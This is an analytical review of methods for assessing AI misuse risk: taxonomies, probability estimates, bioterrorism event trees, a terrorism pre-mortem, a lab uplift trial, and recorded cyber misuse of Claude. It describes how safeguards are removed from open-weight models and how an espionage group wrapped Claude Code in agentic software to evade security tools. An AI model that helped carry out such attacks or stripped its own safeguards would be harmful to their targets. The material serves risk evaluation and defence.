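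For these lower levels, assessors can draw on incident databases, published lists of risks and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For example, they might take ATT&CK's entry on phishing and add an AI-driven version under the category "knowledge of psychology". The framework therefore derives its top categories from first principles but relies partly on recorded cases for its detail.

The 2025 paper left the full derivation of the categories to another paper, then in preparation. Without it, readers can see that the four categories are sensible, but can't check why dangerous knowledge is divided into five fields rather than six. The categories are also designed to overlap, which breaks Nickerson and colleagues' rule against overlap. This does little harm in a search, where the only effect is some time wasted on finding the same scam twice.

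A bigger limitation for misuse is that no category describes the attacker or the defender. Affordances cover much of what NIST means by access, but assessors have to add the attacker's skill and money, and the target's defences, to each scenario they write.

### From a capability to a harm and back

In what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, assessors suppose that one aspect of an AI system is as strong as it could plausibly become and leave the system's other properties as they are. They do this to find the level at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. For example, they might examine psychosocial navigation in a hypothetical chatbot that can use software tools and remember months of conversation.

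The assessors then consider what could go wrong if the chatbot were good at this, and if it were bad at it. A competent chatbot could help an attacker befriend a water company's employees and eventually talk one of them into handing over a password. An incompetent one might not detect that a long series of friendly messages is manipulation, so it would never refuse.

The two can also combine. Suppose the chatbot is excellent at winning trust but poor at foreseeing consequences. An attacker who only wanted a ransom might follow its bad advice and wreck the pumps. The model's mistake makes the attack worse here, although evaluators tend to find a model's mistakes reassuring.

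Next, the assessors trace the scenario forward. The employee hands over the password, the attacker reaches the control system, the pumps stop, and a city loses its water. To help with this step, Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 "propagation operators", or ways a harm can start, spread or grow. They include targeted misuse, the accumulation of small harms, and the deliberate removal of a system's guardrails by a third party.

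The assessors also work backward from the city without water. Somebody must have had access to the controls and known which ones to change, and the company must have failed to restore the supply by hand. Since the attacker needs knowledge of water systems as well as charm, the assessors have to consider the chatbot's knowledge of critical infrastructure alongside its social skills. Working backward also reveals routes that don't require friendship, such as bribery or a software flaw.

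Backward tracing is similar to what Meta does with its catastrophic outcomes. Forward tracing can also lead to hazards the evaluator didn't expect. For example, an evaluator who associates long, affectionate conversations with romance scams might otherwise never think of an attacker targeting a water company, although both require much the same conversational skill.

The assessors can look for other combinations by pairing properties systematically. About 60 aspects make nearly 1,800 pairs, which is too many to study closely, but ten groups make only 45. The standard assessment that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend includes pairs and rates risks by group. Combinations of three or more are too numerous to work through, so for these they suggest collecting known and imagined threats.

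### Estimating severity and likelihood

The workbook has six levels of severity. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, level 2 at 20 deaths or $200 million, and level 6 at 500 million deaths. Likelihood has nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues use these broad bands because nobody knows enough to give an exact probability for an unprecedented event.

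To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities of successive steps, as Murray and colleagues did. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". For the attack on the water company, the assessors might split the last term in two and make these invented estimates for the coming year:

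| Step, given the steps before it | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can keep up a convincing friendship for months | 90% |
| Somebody uses it this way against a water company | 20% |
| An employee hands over useful access | 10% |
| The attacker causes at least $200 million in damage | 5% |

The product is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. That falls in likelihood level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The workbook combines this with severity level 2 to give a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Doubling any of the last three estimates would move the likelihood up a band and the risk level to 4.

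The breakdown is more useful than the score because evaluators can use it to choose what to test. Testing whether the chatbot can sustain a friendship would refine only the 90% estimate, which can't rise much. Evaluators would learn more by testing whether it can befriend hundreds of employees at once, which would raise the chance that one of them gives in, or whether it can explain an unfamiliar control system to an amateur. The score is also an absolute risk, so estimating the chatbot's uplift would require a second estimate without it.

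They must record their evidence and assumptions, likely biases, and how far the result depends on each critical assumption. Here they might write that the 10% comes from cases of human deception and assumes one employee's password is enough. A reviewer who knows that water companies require a second person's approval can then correct that figure and keep the rest.

The workbook's summary reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of properties. If assessors found 100 independent scenarios like the one above, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, the summary would still show a 3. But the chance of at least one happening would be about 5%, which would rate a 5 on the same scale. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

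### Unknown knowns and known unknowns

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They treat the search for risks as sampling, and classify the risks it might find by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

"Unknown knowns" are risks that assessors have overlooked but that other people already understand, at least implicitly. For example, fraud investigators may know how con artists recruit insiders, but nobody testing the chatbot has thought to ask them. Assessors look for these risks by filling gaps between those they have already found. "Known unknowns" are risks that people are aware of but don't understand. An evaluator may expect AI agents to manage thousands of false friendships but not know when they will be able to, or how victims and banks would react. To assess these risks, assessors have to extrapolate beyond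 current evidence.

Asking a wider range of specialists can reveal an unknown known within an afternoon, whereas a known unknown may take experiments or years of observation to understand. The framework probably helps most with overlooked risks, since it makes assessors consider subjects they would otherwise skip. Wisakanto and colleagues say it can't fully address "unknown unknowns", which people neither expect nor understand. For these, they recommend repeated assessment and a generous safety margin.

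### Exhaustive categories can still be uninformative

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, set out to build categories that leave nothing out. They use a decision tree about accountability, with questions about whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting as a unified group, and whether they intended it. The branches end in six types of risk:

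- AI with many creators, none of whom is clearly accountable
- AI whose impact is bigger than its creators expected
- AI that was meant to have a large impact but turns out worse than expected
- harm that creators knowingly allow as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit
- criminals using AI as a weapon
- states using AI as a weapon

Every societal-scale harm must fall somewhere in such a tree, because each branching covers all possible answers. This guarantee comes from logic and requires no knowledge of AI or attackers. An evaluator could get the same guarantee by dividing all misuse according to whether the attack involves a pathogen. That division would not help the evaluator choose a test, because the non-pathogen category would contain romance scams, power cuts and every non-biological attack that nobody has imagined yet.

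Adding questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the evaluator also asks whether the attacker is a state and whether the target is an individual, the three questions produce eight cells that still cover everything. One cell contains attacks without a pathogen, by non-state attackers, on targets other than individuals. Ransomware at a bakery and the attack on the water company both belong there, but they call for quite different tests.

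A cell is informative if an evaluator can use it to choose a capability to test, people to test it with and a result that would cause concern. "Criminals using AI as a weapon" is too broad to guide those choices. "Psychosocial navigation" is better, since it at least suggests a test of sustained persuasion, but no logical argument shows that the list it belongs to is complete. Logical completeness usually depends on a "no" or "everything else" branch, which is the branch the evaluator knows least about.

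Critch and Russell's tree is also useful for drawing attention to problems that a list of attackers would never include, through its category for harms with no accountable creator. For misuse, though, it can be unclear even which branch a case belongs on. A gang that runs scams on a commercial chatbot is using AI criminally, but the chatbot's developer may also have known about the scams and allowed them to continue. Whether the case belongs under crime or knowing indifference depends on whose accountability is at issue, and the evaluator would need the same test either way.

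### Can the method work without known failures?

Classical risk assessment assumes that people can specify most failures in advance. A nuclear engineer, for example, can list a reactor's pumps and valves, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, whose workings are opaque and whose uses are open-ended. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about the standard ways of finding hazards. In one of them, engineers go through a process and ask what would happen if there were more of something, less of it or none, which is easier to do with the flow through a pipe than with a general-purpose chatbot.

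Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise the same concern from within safety engineering. They expect many quantitative safety methods to work poorly for frontier AI and consider it unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. Misuse adds a further difficulty because an attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, can look for a new way to cause harm after engineers have blocked the old one.

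Wisakanto and colleagues largely accept the objection. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They reply that developers have to make decisions anyway, and that a structured search with recorded assumptions is better than a list of familiar risks. This argument is partly persuasive, because a team that must consider 60 aspects will probably think of some scenarios it would otherwise have missed, and outsiders can at least see what it considered.

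The structure could also narrow the search. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may focus too narrowly on the categories and examples they are given and overlook stranger possibilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's related warning that a taxonomy without empirical data behind it can give a misleading sense of completeness. A filled-in workbook may look thorough even if every scenario in it is a variation on the examples supplied.

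The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is stronger. Wisakanto and colleagues report no trial comparing the results of separate assessors who applied the framework to the same system. At the time of the paper, the workbook was an early version in initial user testing. Risk specialists who reviewed it liked the way it breaks scenarios down and traces them in both directions, but they wanted assessors to do calibration exercises before starting an assessment. In the paper's own comparison of methods, probabilistic risk assessment scores high for covering threats to society and low for enforcing objectivity. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but their judgment isn't independent because Wisakanto is a co-author.

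To handle disagreements within a team, the framework adapts the Delphi procedure that Murray and colleagues used. The team discusses its estimates and keeps the highest one that remains. This guards against complacency, but it could also hide how much the members disagreed at first, which a trial would need to measure.

Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give several teams the same AI system, some with the workbook and some with only a list of familiar risks. Outside specialists could then judge the scenarios without knowing which team wrote them. Researchers could also check whether teams with the workbook agreed with one another. If two teams put the same scenario two likelihood levels apart, their estimates could differ by a factor of ten to a thousand. Their written assumptions should show which step they disagreed about.

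## Biological and chemical attacks: building scenarios with almost no precedents

Anyone estimating the likelihood of a biological or chemical attack has very little history to go on. In the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, terrorists who experimented with weapons of mass destruction produced only fairly crude ones, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Taking reassurance from this risks what Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. An empty record still provides some evidence about the likelihood of an attack, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

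### What zero attacks can show

Suppose attacks of a certain kind happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). To put an upper limit on λ, analysts can look for the rate at which an empty record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the annual rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

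The public has had access to capable chatbots for about four years. Four years without an attack give an upper bound of 0.75 attacks a year, so the record can't rule out three attacks every four years. Fifty years without an attack give a bound of 0.06 a year, or about one attack every 17 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next decade would be 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand a year would take 3,000 years without an attack. Even at that rate, an attack that could kill a million people would mean an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

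The bound also assumes that λ is the same every year, which is unlikely if AI is making attacks easier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack, much as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. If AI raised either rate, λ would rise.

When the rate changes from year to year, an empty record limits only the sum of the yearly rates, which can't be much above 3. If the rate doubled every year, for example, most of that sum would come from the last two years.

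| Upper bound on next year's rate | After 4 empty years | After 50 empty years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Rate doubles every year | 3.2 | 3.0 |

If the rate is constant, the long record gives a bound more than twelve times lower than the short one does, but it barely lowers the bound if the rate is doubling. Nobody knows how fast the real rate is changing, or whether it is changing at all, and finding out requires evidence about AI rather than more years of waiting.

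Failed attempts would be more informative than years without an attack. If 20 groups had tried and failed, the same reasoning would put the next group's chance of success below about 15%. But groups that fail tend to keep quiet about it, and suspicious chatbot conversations like those Anthropic has found may not be attempts.

Expert forecasts can also be wrong or hard to judge. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska et al., 2011) cites an American commission that thought terrorists would very likely use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. The forecast looks wrong if the commission meant an attack with mass casualties, but it is much harder to judge if a crude device that hurt few people would count.

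### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to make up for the lack of past attacks by using event trees, a method from nuclear safety. Its 2006 assessment, which followed a presidential directive, covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. An event tree for a reactor might start with a loss of coolant and branch according to whether each safety system works. Engineers give every branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path.

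DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the assessment. The review committee's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* sets out the tree's 17 stages, from the decision to attack, through the choice of target and agent, to the official response. The attacker makes a choice at 12 of these stages, and the authorities may detect or stop the attack at the other five.

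The first three stages had 4, 8 and 28 possible outcomes, which makes 896 paths, and all 17 stages together allowed for about a billion. Many paths ended early, for example because the authorities stepped in, so the trees for individual agents contained between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios.

Most of these branches had no observed frequencies, so DHS asked specialists for the probabilities. For each outcome, the specialists gave a distribution of plausible probabilities instead of a single number, and a computer drew from those distributions 500 times.

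The committee thought this made the specialists' task much harder for no benefit. If a specialist thinks the chance of some outcome is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the overall chance is 20%, and using 20% from the start would have given the same expected result.

DHS then ranked the agents by expected deaths, but it rescaled the figures to add up to 1 and didn't publish the total it had divided by. An agent with a score of 0.3 accounted for 30% of the total risk, whether that total was ten expected deaths or ten thousand. An official could see which agent ranked highest but not whether any agent justified the cost of a vaccine programme.

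The committee credited DHS with laying out the steps of an attack and identifying which agents to assess. The tree was useful for organising scenarios. The committee objected mainly to the probabilities on the attacker's branches.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Unlike a storm, a terrorist may respond to a town's defences by choosing another town. In its 2008 report for the National Academies, the committee called it a fundamental problem that DHS had represented terrorists' decisions only as random events. It argued that analysts should work out the probability of an attacker choosing a course of action from what attackers want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences, rather than enter that probability as an input.

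An invented example shows how much this can matter. A successful attack on target A would kill 100 people, and one on target B would kill 80. An attack on either has a 50% chance of success. Specialists estimate that terrorists would choose A 70% of the time. The government can protect only one target. It picks A, which cuts an attack's chance of success there to 10%.

| Expected deaths per attack | Before | After | Reduction |
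|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker keeps choosing A 70% of the time | 47 | 19 | 60% |
| Attacker chooses the target with more expected deaths | 50 | 40 | 20% |

With fixed probabilities, the protection looks three times as effective as it would be against an attacker who notices it. The error matters most for deciding where to invest in defences, the decision DHS wanted the assessment to inform.

Safeguards on AI models raise the same problem. If one developer blocks dangerous questions about biology, a determined attacker can try a competitor's model or download one. Some blocked users will give up and others will end up with a weaker model, but a developer who counts every blocked user as a prevented attack will overestimate the benefit.

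The committee recommended using other models alongside event trees. In one, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack; another uses game theory. These models allow for adaptation, but they still need assumptions about what attackers want, such as whether an attacker with a grudge against one target would switch to another. The evidence for these assumptions is also thin.

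The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to the assessment on different grounds. It quoted a senior intelligence official's 2006 testimony that the key questions were about the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries, and that looking at technology alone could lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios". Developers who test only what a model knows about biology are open to the same criticism.

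### How DHS and its defenders replied

The committee advised against using the assessment, in either its 2006 form or the revision DHS proposed for 2008, until DHS had corrected its faults. DHS read the criticism as nearly rejecting event trees altogether. It commissioned a review of the literature on using them to model intelligent adversaries and polled risk analysis specialists. In its technical review, DHS also complained that parts of the report went well beyond a review of methods, and that many of the main recommendations repeated the committee's interim report. According to the committee, DHS had accepted those interim recommendations, but by May 2007 the committee had seen no progress that made them unnecessary.

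DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions, leaving itself to decide which ones qualified. It had already planned to add wider economic losses to the 2008 edition, which addressed a complaint about what the assessment measured but not the one about how attackers choose.

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a machine failure.

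Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that attackers often know things the analyst doesn't. If a guard is asleep on half of all nights, an analyst who knows only this would give an intruder a 50% chance of getting past. But an intruder who checks first will come only when the guard is asleep and will get past every time, so the analyst's estimate is too low even though it is right about how often the guard sleeps.

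Ezell and colleagues have a point if the aim is to describe the risk under today's defences, because an expert can try to allow for what attackers might know. But the 2006 tree was meant to guide investment, and the committee's objection seems decisive for that purpose because fixed probabilities couldn't show how attackers would react to the investment.

### Imagining the first AI-enabled attack

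In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out what would have caused the failure, without first estimating probabilities. In October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues at Harvard applied this method to terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They start from a future cyber, biological or chemical attack and look for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed to it. They want to find decisions that someone could still change, whereas companies that start from a catastrophic outcome, such as Meta, use the result mainly to decide what to test.

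In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper explained that a major event is defined by thresholds taken from laws on frontier AI. As in California's SB 53, these are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He also said that the path back from an attack depends on the kind of model involved.

If the attacker tricked a closed model into helping, the attack traces back to safeguards its developer left out or skimped on, from filtering the training data to monitoring users. Casper says the best refusal training now takes over a million hours on specialised chips. He thinks a closed model with every layer of safeguards can be very secure, though not perfectly.

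If the attacker used an open-weight model, most of those layers were never available. Casper estimates that retraining such a model costs at most a few thousand dollars. He says a keyword search on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 models whose refusals someone has already removed. The distributor's decisions about what to host therefore matter, as does the developer's decision to release the weights. Casper sees governments' task as making catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure.

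The method works well for finding neglected precautions, but it can't show how much each one matters. Analysts who use it start by assuming that AI contributed to the attack, so they will always find a decision about AI to blame. Investigators of a real attack might conclude that the attackers would have succeeded anyway.

### Which predictions could anyone score?

The pre-mortem ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, and two hypothetical scenarios of such an attack. The scenarios are illustrations and shouldn't be scored as forecasts, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario had five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all five would be right only about a third of the time.

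Predictions are more useful when people can tell whether they have failed. Casper's comments to the Gazette vary a good deal in this respect:

| Casper's expectation | What would count against it | Could outsiders score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm is most likely to come through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks | A first major event of another kind, such as an AI-assisted bombing | Yes, if investigators can establish what AI contributed |
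| The model will probably be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded | An attack using a closed model with strong safeguards | Only if someone graded the safeguards beforehand |
| An open-weight model may match the cyber abilities of mid-2026's leading closed models by around Christmas | No such model by then | Yes, by running the same tests on both |
| There are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already | Nothing specific | No |

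The second expectation matters most to a developer, and it is also the easiest to reinterpret after an attack so that it still seems correct. Once a closed model had helped someone kill 50 people, hardly anyone would describe its safeguards as strong. An independent body could solve this by grading each model's safeguards on release. Evidence may also be missing, because the developer of a closed model may have logs of the attacker's conversations, while an attacker who ran a downloaded model at home may leave none.

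There is some reason to doubt that the first major event will be biological, chemical or cyber. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said it had used leading AI systems to improve its bombs, tactics and security. None of the known cases had reached the scale of a catastrophic attack. This pattern fits the view in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with effects that build up gradually rather than transform terrorism. An evaluator who tested only for biological, chemical and cyber threats would miss this kind of help.

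Without a deadline, even well-worded predictions about a first attack can't fail until one happens, and that attack will be a single case. Getting seven out of nine right would be impressive only if the predictions were fairly independent and not already obvious. If several of them followed from the attacker's use of an open-weight model, one lucky guess about the model could make them all correct.

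### What a laboratory trial can add

Evaluators can measure whether AI makes part of an attack easier without waiting for one to happen. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to AI, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory.

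The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for a complex piece of virology. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

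The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial showed no significant benefit. But nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

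After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish them.

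Participants with AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and that novices may not notice when a model is wrong.

The trial was also a rare check on expert judgement, which the field depends on. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, the one for the AI group by a factor of five. DHS had built its event tree on thousands of probability estimates from experts that nobody could check this way.

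To see what the trial contributes to an estimate of risk, suppose that five groups attempt an attack each decade and that each has a 1% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.05 per decade. Applying the trial's estimate of 1.42 to the whole attack would raise this to 0.07, and applying the top of the interval would raise it to 0.13. If AI also doubled the number of groups that try, which no laboratory trial could have predicted, both results would double.

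Applying the estimate to a whole attack is a big assumption, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Under Zhang's attacker profiles, they were novices with professional facilities, a combination that may be rare among real attackers. Someone with training might benefit more from the same models because they could spot the mistakes, or less because they needed less help.

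The result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their findings about six months after it ended. They warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A developer could repeat the trial with a newer model before releasing it, but would need far more than 153 participants, or easier tasks, to measure a modest effect with any confidence.

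## What recorded misuse shows about the classifications

Researchers and companies have now recorded hundreds of cases of people using AI for fraud, propaganda and hacking, but still almost none of people using it for biological attacks. Researchers can check earlier classifications against these cases, and some have used the cases to build new classifications.

### Two forecasts from before the records

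Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI when they wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a forecast of AI misuse over the next five years. They reasoned from the properties of AI systems, such as how easily people can copy them and how much distance they let an attacker keep from the victim. They sorted the resulting threats into digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and deception), and gave 19 examples.

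Recorded misuse has matched the digital examples most closely. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use AI to evade detection, for instance by testing variants of a malicious program against security tools to see which went undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents did much the same, checking whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilding the malware until they no longer did. The same document covers propaganda and systems for monitoring dissidents, which Brundage and colleagues had listed under political security.

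The physical examples included drone swarms and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a government minister. The records of misuse discussed below contain nothing similar, but they mostly cover systems that generate text, images or code, so a drone attack could happen without appearing in them.

The timing was less accurate. The five years ended in early 2023, and it was September 2025 before Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which AI did much of the hacking, against roughly thirty targets. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected AI attacks within 12 months. Nobody can say whether they were wrong, because an attack that uses AI can look just like one that uses human labour or simple automation.

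The 19 examples don't include sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material or biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues did foresee realistic fake video, but their example was a political leader appearing to say something inflammatory, and they missed one of its main uses, making sexual images of people without their consent. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that many tools for making such content are free or cheap and require no expertise. Brundage and colleagues had warned that their list wasn't exhaustive and that people would invent uses they hadn't foreseen.

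University College London (UCL) tried to rank threats as well as list them. In February 2019, it brought together 31 people from universities, business, police and government to rate possible AI-enabled crimes over the next 15 years. They rated each crime on its potential harm, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. Deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) ranked highest of the 18 types of crime, according to UCL's announcement, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

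The scoring rule made it hard for an unprecedented catastrophe to rank highly. The organisers added the scores for harm and profit, then those for achievability and difficulty of stopping, and used the lower of the two sums. Suppose a devastating crime totals 5 for harm and profit but −3 for achievability and difficulty of stopping, because criminals can't yet carry it out. Its final score is −3, which puts it below a nuisance with 0 for both sums. This suits a police force deciding what to prepare for first, but an evaluator needs to know whether AI is about to make the devastating crime achievable, and the ranking doesn't show that.

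Later records confirm that deepfakes are common, though a count of cases can't show that they are the most serious threat. Another of UCL's six highest-rated crimes, a terrorist attack using driverless vehicles, doesn't appear in the records discussed here. The forecast runs until 2034, so it could still prove right.

Both exercises predicted AI's general effect on crime better than they predicted particular attacks. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper and easier to scale. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. But forecasts this broad are easy to get right and do little to help an evaluator choose a test.

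### Building categories from cases

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy on both earlier literature and reported cases of misuse. The team, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used a monitoring tool and a keyword search to collect media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, they had 191 left. They took their first categories from the literature and revised them as they read the reports.

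The final taxonomy has 18 tactics, ten that use an AI system's abilities and eight that attack the system itself. Some of the distinctions are finer than anything in the 2018 forecast. A phone call in President Biden's voice that discourages people from voting is "impersonation", because the caller uses the fake voice to act on his behalf. A photograph altered to show detained protesters smiling is "appropriated likeness". Sexual images have their own categories, partly because companies generally ban them regardless of how people use them.

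Most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues found took little technical skill. The most common tactics involved imitating people or falsifying evidence, usually to influence opinion, commit fraud or make a profit. Most of the eight attacks on AI systems came from researchers' demonstrations. NIST's taxonomy concentrates on attacks on AI systems, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would miss most of the recorded misuse.

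Some recorded uses were troubling but broke no rules, such as political messages that were neither clearly authentic nor clearly deceptive. NIST's definition of misuse would exclude these because it requires the user to get around a restriction.

But a taxonomy built from cases can go out of date as quickly as the cases do. Eighteen months after the collection ended, attackers were using AI to run large parts of an espionage campaign. The campaign fits Marchal and colleagues' category of "scaling and amplification", which covers any use of AI to automate work. But an evaluator would need very different tests for that campaign than for the category's own example, an experiment in which researchers sent AI-written emails to state legislators.

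Rodriguez and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing their attack categories from recorded attempts to use AI and taking the stages of an attack from two older frameworks, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, which also cover attacks without AI. Their framework can therefore include a stage at which nobody has yet recorded an attacker using AI.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

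Anthropic has since published figures on the stages of an attack at which people use its AI model, Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did with Claude and matched the summaries to the ATT&CK catalogue. The matching produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

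| What people used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

If evaluators ranked their tests by these shares, lateral movement would come near the bottom, even though it was the capability that mattered most in Gekker and colleagues' insider example. A low share can mean that attackers don't need AI's help with a step, that few of them get that far, that they use another tool for it, or that the model refuses. Only the first would be a good reason to skip the test.

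Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because it appears to give extra weight to lateral movement and similar techniques.

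Users' own skill made little difference to how many techniques they used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), which means it accounts for about 8% of the variation in that part of the score.

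These results raise doubts about taxonomies that grade attackers by skill, including RAND's levels and Zhang's profiles. If AI can supply the techniques, an attacker's own training is less useful for predicting what they might attempt. It may still be very useful for predicting whether they succeed, which the score isn't designed to do. Anthropic's choice of accounts may also have weakened the relationship. It included only those with enough detail to map to ATT&CK, which could have left out people who asked for help with just one or two techniques. If most of those people were unskilled, skilled and unskilled users would look more alike in the sample than they were overall.

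The type of interface made no detectable difference to risk either. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the rest had used the chat or programming interface. But Anthropic runs the model and its safeguards in all three cases, and the data wouldn't include anyone using downloaded weights, so this doesn't show that access is unimportant.

### What ATT&CK leaves out

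The espionage campaign of September 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although its operators used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude Code that let it run hacking tools, decide what to do next and carry out one stage after another with little human input.

ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps, but when Guru and colleagues did their analysis, it had none for an AI system choosing and connecting them. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. The researchers had searched the summaries for ATT&CK techniques, so they would not have recorded anything else as an observation.

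They propose new categories for autonomy, decision-making and the coordination of several stages, and Anthropic says it is discussing changes with MITRE. The six dimensions that recur in the wider literature have a similar gap. The access dimension may record that an attacker used an agent, and the attack lifecycle dimension may record the stages at which the agent helped, but neither shows whether a person or the agent decided on each step.

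### Seven areas of harm

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers more than hacking. It divides the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas. The table compares these areas with the closest examples from Brundage and colleagues and the closest tactics from Marchal and colleagues.

| Anthropic's area | Closest example from 2018 | Closest tactic from 2024 |
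|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Automated hacking | Scaling and amplification |
| Influence operations | Personalised disinformation | Sockpuppeting (running invented online personas) |
| Surveillance | State surveillance to suppress dissent | None |
| Scams and fraud | Automated social engineering | Impersonation |
| Biological misuse | None | None |
| Conventional weapons development | Weaponised drones and robots | None |
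| Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) | Copying a model by querying it | Model extraction |

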